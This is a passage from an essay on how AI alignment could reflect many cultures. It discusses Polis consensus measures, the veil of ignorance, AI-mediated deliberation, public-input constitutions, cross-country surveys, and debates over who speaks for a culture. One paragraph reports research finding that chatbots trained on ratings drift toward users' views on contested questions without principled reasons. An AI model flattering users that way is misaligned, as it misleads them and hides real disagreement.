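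The Computational Democracy Project warns that its measure can vary a good deal with the groups. Its *Opinion Groups* defines these as participants who tend to agree with each other, rather than as nations or cultures, so nobody has to assume that all Koreans think alike. But a people with only a handful of members among the participants may not form a group, and the product then gives them no protection. On Remesh, the organisers usually fix the groups in advance, for instance as Israelis and Palestinians. That protects a small nation against a large one, but not the dissenters within it.

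When groups differ in size, Polis can rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one that majorities of both groups support. Blair and colleagues imagine groups of 70 and 30 participants, and a statement that 60 people support. If 60% of each group supports it, the product of the two support rates is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group support it but only 30 of the large group do, the product is 0.43. Organisers may want this result where a minority has long gone unheard, but they should know that they have chosen it.

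A candidate's rank under Polis's measure can depend heavily on a single division of voters into groups. In 2007, 2,836 French voters marked every presidential candidate they approved of, and 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist. When Blair and colleagues applied the measure to these votes, the groups the software happened to draw put him 11th of 12 candidates.

They propose measures that do not rely on a single division. To score a statement, they split the participants into those who agree and those who disagree with another statement, then check support for the first statement on both sides. They repeat this for every other statement and average the results. Bayrou came first on both measures they tested. On one of them, a statement scores well if many pairs of its supporters disagree about most other things.

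Blair and colleagues also deleted some of the French votes to imitate a real Polis discussion, where participants typically cast only about 15% of the possible votes. Polis's ranking became unreliable and, with very few votes, could even run opposite to the ranking from the complete data. Their own measures stayed fairly stable. However, they were testing their own proposals, and they formed the groups only once, whereas Polis updates them as votes arrive, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well Polis performs. Their measures also detect only divisions that appear in the votes, so they would miss a cultural division over who should hear a diagnosis if nobody submitted a statement about it.

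### Choosing without knowing your place

People vote knowing who they are, so their votes partly reflect what would benefit them. Rawls's veil of ignorance is meant to prevent this by having people choose their society's principles without knowing their own place in it. Someone who doesn't know whether he is rich, for example, can't favour the rich for his own benefit. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists what the veil hides, including social status, race, gender, abilities, education and psychological dispositions. The veil also hides people's religion and their ideas about how to live.

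Rawls thought that people in this position would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes in full. The first is that everyone should have the same basic liberties. The second is that inequalities are acceptable only if they attach to positions that are open to all on fair terms and if they benefit the worst-off most.

The economist John Harsanyi used a thought experiment similar to Rawls's veil but disagreed with him about which rule people should choose behind it. Suppose one rule would give three people lives worth 9, 9 and 2 on some scale, and another would give each of them 6. Harsanyi reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being any of the three should choose the first rule, because its average is 6.7 rather than 6. Rawls would choose the second, because the worst-off person gets 6 instead of 2.

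Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested which principles people actually choose for an AI assistant. Gabriel, who had suggested the veil as a way to find principles for AI, was one of the researchers. In a game about harvesting trees, some players had dense fields and others sparse ones. The assistant could help the players with the best fields, which would increase the total harvest, or those with the worst. Some participants chose the assistant's principle knowing which field they had, and others chose before they knew.

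Across five studies with 2,508 participants, those behind the veil of ignorance chose to help the worst-off more often than other participants did, and more often stood by that choice when they reconsidered it. The difference came from their giving more thought to fairness, and was not explained by their political views or attitudes to risk. This counts against the suspicion that people behind a veil favour the worst-off only because they fear being among them.

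The experiment hid only the player's field. Hiding people's culture from them is much harder, because they use it to judge which principle is fair. A designer of such an exercise can handle culture in at least three ways.

- **People keep their cultural beliefs and don't know their position.** A man who thinks sons should hear bad news first must then ask whether he would accept the rule if he turned out to be the mother. If he would not, his support for it may have been partly self-interest. But he may sincerely say that he would, and someone from another culture may sincerely say the opposite.
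- **People set aside their culture too.** They then need something else to choose with. Rawls gives them a list of things that he thinks people want whatever their plans, such as liberties, opportunities and income, and assumes that each person seeks these without taking an interest in how the others do.
- **People know about the different cultures but not which is theirs.** They look for a rule that would be tolerable in any of them.

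In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel objected to the demand to set aside one's culture. He argued that it assumes a self that exists apart from its attachments, when some attachments partly make people who they are. The son in the clinic can easily imagine being poor, but he may find it much harder to imagine being nobody's son and still having a view about what sons owe their mothers.

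Rawls replied that the veil only restricts which arguments people may use. A citizen can decline to argue from her religion while still believing it, just as a juror can disregard a remark she heard once the judge has ruled it out. This answers the worry about what people can imagine. But after everyone has ruled out their cultural beliefs, too little may remain to decide who should hear about a scan first, since a list of liberties and incomes gives hardly any guidance on that.

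A veil of ignorance looks more promising if people behind it know the cultures but not their own place among them. Someone who might turn out to be a patient who wants to know, a patient who does not, or a son would probably choose a rule of asking each patient beforehand. However, she must also weigh the harm to a family that finds the question offensive against a patient's loss of control over her last months. If those values have no common measure, the veil does not provide one. Comparing people from several countries behind the same veil would show how often they agree on that judgment.

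### Writing a common statement

In deliberation, unlike in voting or hypothetical choice, people can hear one another's reasons and change their minds. It is usually slow and limited to small groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, used language models to do part of the work. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who held that norms are valid only if everyone affected could accept them in free discussion.

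1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question of public policy.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings to choose one.
4. The members read the statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group chooses among the results.

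Blair and colleagues note that the system combines the rankings with the Schulze method. This method compares every pair of drafts by majority, and where the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), it gives more weight to the larger ones. It therefore always yields a winner or a tie, though like any other voting rule it must break one of Arrow's conditions.

The studies involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to converge. The researchers found the same pattern in an online citizens' assembly that matched the population of the United Kingdom. The participants disagreed about British politics, but they shared a country, a language and a set of institutions. The results are good evidence that a machine can help such people agree on a statement,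 but much weaker evidence that it can help people who have none of this in common.

Unlike a vote on fixed statements, the method can produce a compromise nobody had thought of. Its weakness is that a skilful drafter can often satisfy everyone by being vague. "The clinic should respect the patient and her family" would probably win the approval of the son and the patients' advocate while giving the clinic no guidance. Asking each participant to apply the final statement to two or three difficult cases would be an easy way to check whether it is too vague.

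Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, give a reason to expect this problem to be worse with chatbots. Developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the models learn to agree with whoever is using them. In a small test of two commercial models, both moved towards users' views on contested questions and seldom gave a principled reason for the change. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that pluralism requires keeping disagreement visible in the conversation as well as collecting a full range of preferences. They studied chatbots with single users, but a mediator that wins approval by smoothing over disagreement would have the same fault. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) also lists this tendency to flatter among the risks of using language models in deliberation, along with bias and invented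 facts. The benefits it lists include simplifying official language so that migrants, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities can take part.

In 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues tried a similar approach in a much more divided setting. About 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used Remesh and language models to write joint statements, including demands to world leaders. Even in the middle of a war, the final statements had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side. But the participants had already chosen to work for peace, so the result is weak evidence of what other Israelis and Palestinians would support.

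### A constitution from American votes

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write one. Participants wrote statements on Polis and voted on other people's. They never spoke to each other, though the project is usually described as deliberation.

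The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, excluding anyone not at all familiar with generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and statements they judged irrelevant, which left 275.

Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers kept the statements with the highest group-informed consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both groups, or about 72% in one and 100% in the other.

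*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The threshold partly addresses this, since neither group could pass a statement that the other rejected. But the criticism still holds for smaller minorities. If 5% of each group belongs to a religious community that objects to a statement, their votes barely affect its score. The average participant also voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 statements, about 14%, which is in the range where Blair and colleagues found Polis's ranking unreliable. Sparse voting probably did less damage here because the participants agreed on so much. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points.

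About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The public also wrote more about what the model should do and less about what it should avoid. The researchers trained a model on each constitution. The one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, such as disability, and the two models performed about equally well at language and mathematics.

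The experiment shows that a company can train a working model on principles the public has chosen. It is less certain that the model follows them, because Huang and colleagues had no direct test for that. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and cultures that share values often differ in how they resolve such conflicts. They say that other publics might choose other principles.

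### Ranking replies in nineteen countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third of them lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. They could explain their answers in their own language but had to be able to read English. In Kenya or Japan, that requirement probably selects people who are better educated and more used to foreign media than their neighbours. A survey can avoid this by using more languages, as UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* did when it covered 21 countries in 36 languages.

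Each participant read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people may reasonably want different answers, and ranked four possible replies to each. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

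The 80% figure measures participants' agreement with OpenAI's rules, not with each other. Suppose it means that a Kenyan and an American each disagree with the company's ranking on 20% of pairs of replies. If they disagree with it on different pairs, they agree with each other on only 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings.

OpenAI looked for preferences common to all participants and used them to propose changes to its rules. After an internal review, it adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others, but it didn't ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. It left disagreements among participants to future research, although it accepts that some reflect cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone. It suggests that a model might eventually have several defaults for people with different values.

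### What the menu leaves out

Choosing among four replies reveals a person's preference only if one of the replies expresses it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how often none of them does. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 ordinary requests in a local language (in India, Hindi or English) and chose one of four replies to each.

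The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, had prepared three of the replies by hand. For many requests, one reply appealed to religion and tradition, one appealed to reason and social change, and one balanced the two. For others, the replies contrasted individual self-expression with economic and physical security. Answers to the World Values Survey differ mainly along these two dimensions. The fourth reply came from a language model without special instructions.

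In all five countries, most people scored near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. A middle score is ambiguous, because someone who always picks the balanced reply gets the same score as someone who picks the religious reply half the time and the secular reply the other half.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional replies. When a model wrote four replies to one request, on average only 15% of the sets of four included a reply that leaned towards tradition.

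This is a problem whenever people are asked to choose between replies from ordinary models. If all four replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" are secular, a devout person can only choose the secular reply she likes best, and she will appear to want much the same thing as an atheist. The problem is easy to reduce. When the researchers asked a model for four replies "that represent diverse values", 60% of the sets included a traditional one. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries, with two thirds of the choices in languages other than English. OpenAI had similarly generated three of its four replies to reflect different opinions.

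A better menu of replies does not by itself show which replies are still missing. Zhang and colleagues knew to look for religious replies because decades of surveys had shown that people differ about religion. Nobody has a comparable list of all the ways a Cree elder and a French engineer might differ about chatbots.

### Seventy countries and few people in each

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that worked with Anthropic on the public constitution, has been asking people around the world about AI every other month in its Global Dialogues. Its report *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds from 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants answered questions and gave their reasons through an online system that uses AI to organise the discussion.

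| Statement | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| AI is a valuable educational tool for children | 81% |
| Fear that children will become emotionally dependent on AI | 87% |
| Support actively discouraging children's attachment to AI | 73% |
| AI companions are acceptable for lonely people | 54% |
| AI romantic partners are acceptable | 17% |
| Trust AI chatbots | 55% |
| Trust the companies that make them | about 34% |

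The answers about children are the best candidates for a shared norm, something like "AI may teach children but should not become their friend". But these percentages combine all the participants, so they can hide differences between cultures. In a note on its method, the Collective Intelligence Project says that one round surveyed 1,000 people from about 70 countries. That is about 14 people per country, and a result from so few can easily be wrong by 25 percentage points. A single round can therefore be used to compare large regions, but not countries or the cultures within them.

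The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues probably include far too many people who already use AI. The organization calls its sample representative, but two thirds of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month. In Pew's survey from the same year, fewer than half of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI.

Later work has moved on to more specific questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a round in which nearly half of the participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders mainly responsible for what AI agents do. The Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* covers the eighth Global Dialogue, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries were asked what economic future they want from AI.

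None of these international exercises was designed to find principles that people in each country accept. Organisers could look for such principles by applying Polis's measure with countries as the groups, but the American threshold would be too strict. With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85% support in each. With 19 countries it would require 98%, and with 70 it would require 99.5%, because each further group multiplies the score by another number below one. Organisers could correct for this by taking the *k*th root of the product for *k* groups, which gives a kind of average that still drops when support is low in any country. They would also need to survey several hundred people per country in their own languages, and to decide whether to give Tuvalu the same weight as India.

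### Whether people could say no

The exercises differ in how much room they gave to people who would prefer not to have the technology.

| Exercise | Participants' task | Room to reject the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Huang and colleagues) | Write and vote on rules for a chatbot | Little: participants could write statements, but moderators removed irrelevant ones |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | Rank four replies from a chatbot | None in the ranking |
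| Five-country survey (Zhang and colleagues) | Choose one of four replies from a chatbot | None |
| Global Dialogues (Collective Intelligence Project) | Answer questions about AI and give reasons | Some: participants could call particular uses unacceptable |

An Amish bishop would have had trouble taking part in the American exercise. The screening questions would probably have excluded him for knowing too little about generative AI. If he had passed, he would have read that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. If he had then written "There should be no such chatbot", the moderators could have removed it as irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on those grounds, because no model can learn it from a list of principles. That was a sensible reason when the goal was to train a model, but the high agreement among participants doesn't extend to whether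 there should be a chatbot at all.

The Global Dialogues came closest to recording a refusal, because participants could reject particular uses of AI, and most rejected AI romantic partners. But if someone who rejects AI as a whole asks for stricter rules for AI than for other apps, the results don't distinguish them from an enthusiast who wants AI to be safe.

Surveys that ask people to choose between replies would benefit from a fifth answer, "I would not want a machine to answer this." For the request "I'm struggling with a loss", the religious and secular replies both come from a chatbot, so a person who thinks the bereaved should hear from a priest, a neighbour or a cousin has nothing to choose. If 5% of Brazilians and 40% of Indians picked the fifth answer, a preference for religious replies among the other Indians would be a poor guide to what Indians want from a chatbot when someone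 dies.

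## Who speaks for a culture, and whether a procedure can be neutral

Adding a fifth answer to the survey would let Indians say that no machine should comfort the bereaved. If 40% chose it, the organisers would still have to decide whether the 40% or the other 60% spoke for India. Governments, scholars and religious leaders also claim to speak for cultures, and they often contradict the surveys and each other.

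Critics of the procedures described so far also argue that appeals to culture are used to excuse abuse, that every procedure favours the people who designed it, and that a consensus depends on leaving out those who won't compromise.

### Rival claims to speak

Suppose the company behind the clinic assistant wants to know what the woman's culture requires. It could ask an official from her country's health ministry, a professor who writes about its philosophy, or a polling firm. The official can sign an agreement and carry it out, but his government may have jailed the people who would contradict him. The professor knows the tradition's arguments, though she may have more in common with professors abroad than with the woman. The polling firm would ask ordinary people for their views, but it could miss concerns that its questions didn't cover.

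Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that attempts to fit language models to cultures usually reduce a culture to fixed demographic categories or superficial facts. They recommend interpretive, qualitative research instead. An interviewer who spent weeks with a family might notice something a questionnaire would miss, such as a daughter saying one thing in front of her father and another to her sister. But the interviewer would then have to decide which statement to report as the family's view.

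Representation in international forums may not be enough either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* draws attention to people who are at a disadvantage there because history disrupted the concepts they use in moral reasoning. For example, a people whose grandparents attended schools that banned their language may have to argue in terms their colonisers taught them.

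### Women and group rights

The most detailed arguments about representation come from a feminist debate over group rights. Group rights are powers or exemptions that a state gives a minority as a group, such as authority over its members' marriages. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin sees a tension between the feminist aim of equality for women and the multiculturalist aim of preserving disadvantaged or endangered groups.

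Her original 1997 essay gave an example from France, where the government in the 1980s quietly let immigrant men bring in more than one wife. When journalists eventually interviewed the wives, the women said polygamy was barely tolerable in the African countries they came from and unbearable in France. Officials had in effect treated the husbands' view as the view of the whole culture.

Okin wanted younger women to take part in any negotiation over group rights, because she thought older women had often been co-opted. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, replies that this sounds a little like "divide and rule", and that liberal values are not so foreign to formerly colonised peoples. Volpp, in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, objects that setting feminism against multiculturalism assumes that minority women are victims of their cultures, an assumption she traces partly to colonialism.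 Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, thinks Okin overlooked other influences on immigrants' cultures, such as their response to racism, but does not reject her main claim about group rights.

The critics have a good case against ranking cultures by how they treat women, but the French example doesn't depend on such a ranking. Nobody had asked the wives, which would be just as troubling if African cultures treated women better than France did.

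Herr's *A Third World Feminist Defense of Multiculturalism* discusses what the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar calls the paradox of multicultural vulnerability. A state that gives a group more power over its own affairs can leave some of the group's members worse off. One of Shachar's cases is Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico. A 1939 rule gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children the rule excluded, sued the Pueblo, but in 1978 the United States Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim.

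A ruling for Martinez would also have had a drawback, because a state that had taken land and power from Native peoples would have been deciding who belonged to one of them. The Pueblo's own members voted to change the rule in 2012, which is an argument for leaving reform to the group, but the vote came 34 years after Martinez lost her case.

In *The Claims of Culture* (2002), the philosopher Seyla Benhabib argues that cultures look like unified wholes mainly to outsiders, while members live among competing stories about what their culture is. She would let groups keep their own rules if members have no fewer rights than the majority, adults can choose whether they belong, and anyone is free to leave. The last condition is weaker than it looks, since a woman who leaves may lose her home and her family. The first condition would rule out the Pueblo's old rule, but it relies on a principle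 of equality that some groups don't accept.

Leaders also influence which changes count as a threat. In *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures*, Uma Narayan describes "selective labelling", in which powerful members of a culture present the changes they like as compatible with it and the ones they dislike as a betrayal of it. For example, a village council might welcome motorbikes and bank loans, then say that a daughter who chooses her own husband is destroying tradition. The council may be sincere, but someone who asks it what the tradition requires will hear one side of a continuing argument within the village.

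### Argument within a culture

The Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im offers a way to take culture seriously without relying on any one spokesman. He holds that a norm gains legitimacy in a culture when members argue for it with reasons that other members already recognise. Outsiders can join a dialogue between cultures, but they can't win the internal argument on the members' behalf, and their pressure may discredit the reformers.

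In a 1992 essay, An-Na'im tested this on the amputation of a thief's hand. International law forbids cruel punishment, and most people outside Islam would call amputation cruel. A Muslim who believes that God prescribed it cannot agree, because that would mean judging God's command by a human standard. Reformers can still argue from Islamic sources that the punishment requires very strict proof, or that it applies only in a society where nobody needs to steal. An-Na'im thought such arguments could greatly restrict amputation in practice, but he did not expect them to abolish it as a matter of Islamic law.

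An-Na'im is candid about this result, which some people will find unacceptable. It also shows how slow the method is, and people harmed by a norm have to live under it while the argument continues. The method also works only where people can disagree without fear, as An-Na'im had reason to know. His teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, argued from the Qur'an for equality between men and women and between Muslims and others, and Sudan's government hanged him in 1985. A procedure that relies on An-Na'im's method therefore has to check whether people can disagree without fear.

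### Culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong examines two ways a government or company might use culture to escape criticism. It can deny that the local culture holds the value it is accused of violating, for instance by claiming that people there never cared about privacy. Or it can say that the culture also holds a conflicting value, such as a belief that the state should intervene. An official who wants to read everyone's messages can use either excuse without showing that anyone agreed to the surveillance.

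Many writers on AI answer by appealing to human rights, which are supposed to hold everywhere. Wong objects that these writers have mostly ignored cultural differences, a problem human rights theorists had recognised long before. Without an explanation of what part, if any, culture should play, the appeal to human rights is incomplete and harder to apply outside the West. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, agrees and adds that cultures which put more weight on the community may not consider individual rights important.

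Wong argues that cultural values belong inside the human rights approach, for both philosophical and practical reasons, but he does not conclude that human rights should give way. If supporters of the approach can say how a right relates to local values, they can answer an official who claims that his culture has no place for it. The risk is that accepting culture as a reason will also give the official more ways to justify rejecting the right. So it matters a good deal whether anyone can tell an excuse from a sincere disagreement.

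The debate over "Asian values" in the 1990s is the best-known test. In *Human Rights*, Nickel (2020) explains that those who invoked these values wanted less emphasis on some human rights, mainly basic freedoms and democratic participation, but did not want to abolish all human rights. They also wanted Western governments to stop criticising them. At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Iran were among the countries that asked for allowances for cultural and economic differences. Western representatives tended to see this as an excuse for repression. The delegates eventually agreed that history and culture must be taken into account, but that every state has a duty to protect all human rights whatever its culture.

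Part of the "Asian values" case had little to do with values. *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights* (Li, 2004) lists among the case's claims that rights are a matter of national sovereignty, and cites a 1991 Chinese government paper that says so. A government could make this claim even if all its citizens were liberals. The claim is about who may criticise whom, so evidence about Confucian ethics neither supports nor undermines it.

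The claim about values faced opposition from inside Asia. Lee Kuan Yew argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1994 that Western-style democracy did not suit East Asian culture. Kim Dae-jung replied in the same journal that Asia had democratic traditions of its own, including the Confucian thinker Mencius's teaching that the people matter more than the ruler. Kim was a Korean dissident whom a military court had sentenced to death, and South Koreans elected him president in 1997. His career shows that Lee, who presented his view as Asia's side against the West, was taking one side in an argument within Asia, though it doesn't prove that Kim read Mencius correctly.

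Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) notes that governments seldom appeal to culture to defend arbitrary killing or slavery. They usually deny that the violation happened. They appeal to culture more often over rights that lack universal agreement, where the disagreement is often about priority. The denials are some evidence of shared values, since a government that hides torture presumably expects its own people to condemn it too.

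Two further checks may help. The first is whether a government follows the value even when doing so is inconvenient. If officials cite social harmony against protesters but not against a factory owner who poisons a village, harmony is probably not their reason. The second is whether citizens may argue publicly that the value means something else. Singapore in the 1990s would have done better on the first check than on the second. An official could pass both checks and still be wrong, but would not be using the value as an excuse.

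Some writers would avoid the problem by giving culture less weight. Cao, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that cultural exceptions weaken the principle of human rights and particularly harm women. *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures in human rights* proposes to judge rights by their consequences, and contends that even a correct account of Confucian or Ubuntu values would not justify the conclusions that others draw from it. (Ubuntu is a southern African ethic that stresses relationships and harmony.) This is partly right, because a tradition can hold a value that isn't good. But evaluating consequences requires deciding which ones count as harms and how serious they are, and cultures differ on the values behind those decisions, such as how to weigh a family's shame against a patient's privacy.

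### What a procedure assumes

Asking each person separately is the obvious way to keep leaders from speaking over other people, but some critics object to it. Jecker and Chung, in *Lessons from li* (2025), note that UNESCO's declaration on bioethics forbids a community leader to consent to anything in place of the individual. They take this as evidence that the declaration is fundamentally individualistic, despite its call for respect for cultural diversity. Okin would presumably say the same clause protects a young woman from her elders. No procedure can satisfy both views, since it has to either require the individual's answer or accept someone else's.

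Procedures also tend to require explicit reasons. LSE's *The polymathics of AI ethics* contrasts a Western emphasis on "knowing that", which people can state and defend in argument, with an emphasis in much ancient Chinese philosophy on "knowing how", which words cannot fully capture. The butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, for example, is skilled with a knife but might argue badly about how to use one. The contrast is too simple, because Aristotle's practical judgment is a kind of knowing how, and the Mohists, an ancient Chinese school, wrote careful formal arguments. Still, in any country, a midwife or a village elder may judge cases very well but explain those judgments badly, and a written exercise will favour people who explain themselves well.

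Bashir, in *some notes on value alignment*, sympathises with Gabriel's search for fair principles but notes that Gabriel mostly leaves open who controls the procedure for choosing them. He adds that control matters more when people disagree about fundamentals, because there is no neutral ground to fall back on.

### Hearing the other side

The English philosopher Stuart Hampshire accepted most of this but thought that one procedural norm still held. He argued in *Justice Is Conflict* (2000) that people will never agree on a single conception of justice or of a good life. But every society needs a way to settle its conflicts without violence, such as a council, a court or a parliament, and a fair way involves hearing the other side, a principle lawyers call *audi alteram partem*.

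Hampshire thought people already understood this norm from their own deliberation. Someone deciding whether to move abroad considers the reasons for and against, and knows that ignoring one side would lead to a poor decision. Public argument has the same structure, with different people in place of the different reasons. The institutions can vary from place to place, and he thought custom would largely settle which ones people trusted.

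The comparison with private thought is less secure than the norm of letting others speak. A tyrant can carefully weigh the pros and cons of a massacre without listening to any of the victims, so the habit of weighing considerations doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to let other people speak. Hampshire's argument from conflict is better, since people who are never heard have less reason to accept the outcome peacefully. Evidence of how widespread the norm is would help, but Curry and colleagues did not look for the norm because it isn't one of their seven kinds of cooperation.

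In a 1995 essay, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu describes the traditional politics of the Akan, a people of Ghana. Each Akan lineage in a town chose a head, and the heads formed a council with the chief. Councillors talked until they reached a consensus. They had to agree about what to do, but not about what was true or good, and members who still had doubts could set them aside so that the council could reach a decision. Wiredu explains the underlying idea with an Akan image of a crocodile whose two heads fight over food, although they share one stomach.

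Wiredu's Akan councillors clearly followed Hampshire's norm of hearing the other side, but they would have found it too weak. Under majority rule, a party with 49% of the votes can speak at every meeting and lose every decision, and Wiredu thinks its members then have no real share in governing. Hampshire, however, expected conflict to continue and did not think that everyone's interests ultimately coincide. The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Eze doubted that too. In his reply to Wiredu, he also questioned whether the chiefs had ruled by persuasion alone, since people regarded their authority as partly sacred.

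An Akan elder and a Swiss voter could both insist on hearing every side but disagree about what counts as a side. The parties to the Akan council were lineages, so a young man with a complaint depended on his lineage head to raise it, and a slave might have had no one to do so.

Recent Confucian work raises a different difficulty, which is how participants treat each other. Jecker and Chung recommend *li*, the Confucian virtue of ritual propriety, as a guide for bioethicists from different traditions. On this view, being moral requires being polite, because everyday courtesies show people whether others respect them. A hearing in which lawyers try to catch witnesses out may let everyone speak but still humiliate some witnesses, who will then say less.

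Confucian tradition supports hearing the other side. The *Classic of Filial Piety* says that a father whose son will argue with him won't fall into wrongdoing. But in the *Analects*, Confucius advises a son whose parents ignore his gentle objections to remain respectful and not to defy them, so the son can object but has no equal part in the decision. Jecker and Chung go further by asking people to treat one another as equals in their capacity to weigh evidence and reach justified beliefs. They argue that their proposal doesn't impose East Asian values on the West, because tolerance, humility and civility are hardly foreign there. That seems right, but the equality they ask for might be more foreign to a traditional Confucian father than to a Western doctor.

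Expecting civility can also make some complaints easier to dismiss. A woman who accuses her elders of cruelty will probably sound rude however she puts it, and people who would rather not listen can then object to her tone. Jecker and Chung also want bioethicists to look for compromises that reflect several traditions. They observe that the World Health Organization's guidance on abortion discusses the ethics of abortion only in terms of individual rights and leaves out the family relationships that matter in Confucian ethics. Adding those relationships would make the guidance fairer to Confucian readers, but it would not settle what a doctor should do when a pregnant woman and her family disagree.

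Hampshire's norm holds up fairly well in these tests. The Akan and Confucian traditions both contain a version of it, though two cases are too few to show that it is universal. In both, someone affected by a decision should have a chance to object before others make it. The traditions differ on who may speak directly, how, and with what weight, and much of the dispute over fair procedures is about these questions.

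### Who draws up the categories

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that AI projects that try to include many values can let people have their say while someone else decides what the discussion is about. In his terms, a project can achieve outcome pluralism, in which a system reflects a range of preferences, without procedural pluralism, in which the people affected have authority over the framing of the problem, the categories, the rule for combining answers and any later revision.

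One of his examples is an attempt to make an image generator produce images of more inclusive public spaces. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations contributed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants also made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers used majority votes to turn these judgments into training data. People favoured the new model's images more often than the old one's, but they often gave a neutral answer. Such an answer might mean that each image was better in a different way, or that nobody can tell from a picture whether a square is safe. A method that needs a winner from each pair cannot use either kind of answer.

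Mushkani accepts simplification, which any computer system needs, when the designers limit what the system is for, explain their choices, keep a record of dissent and let people appeal. His evidence consists of 11 interviews with experts and three projects of his own, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. But the public-input exercises described earlier fit his description. For example, Americans wrote the statements for Anthropic's public constitution, while the researchers set the topic and moderators decided which statements were relevant.

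In the clinic, a form with the heading "Patient's preference" and a box for one name would cause the same trouble. A woman who thinks the decision belongs to her and her sisters together can write something in the box, but she has no way to say on the form that the heading is wrong. A space for comments would help a little, and it would help more if someone at the company had to read the comments and could change the form.

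### People who reject compromise

A procedure can let people challenge its categories and still fail to accommodate someone who refuses to share decisions with others. In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host, Lucas Perry, asked Gabriel about religious fundamentalists who think that building advanced AI is playing God. Gabriel conceded that this challenged his argument. He said that a pluralist project may have to impose its values on people who hold exclusionary beliefs and will not compromise, and that "in a sense, they are dominated".

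Gabriel then asked why it should be permissible to impose values on these people and not on anyone else. He tentatively answered that talk of pluralism rests on a moral claim that people are entitled not to be dominated, as long as they are prepared not to dominate others and accept that everyone has equal moral standing. He wasn't sure this answer was final, but he doubted that anyone could avoid making some claim of this kind. He also pointed out that those who reject human rights oppose something that a great many people endorse on reflection. That may reassure the majority, but it can't be the whole justification, because Gabriel himself holds that wide agreement can be mistaken.

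Perry's example combines two kinds of people whom the procedure should treat differently. Someone who thinks that building advanced AI is playing God may have no wish to rule anybody. Like the Amish, he may only want to live without it, or to persuade others to stop. Gabriel's claim gives a reason to exclude a person who would force his view on everyone if he could, but it gives no reason to exclude someone like this. A company in a hurry might find it convenient to call both extremists.

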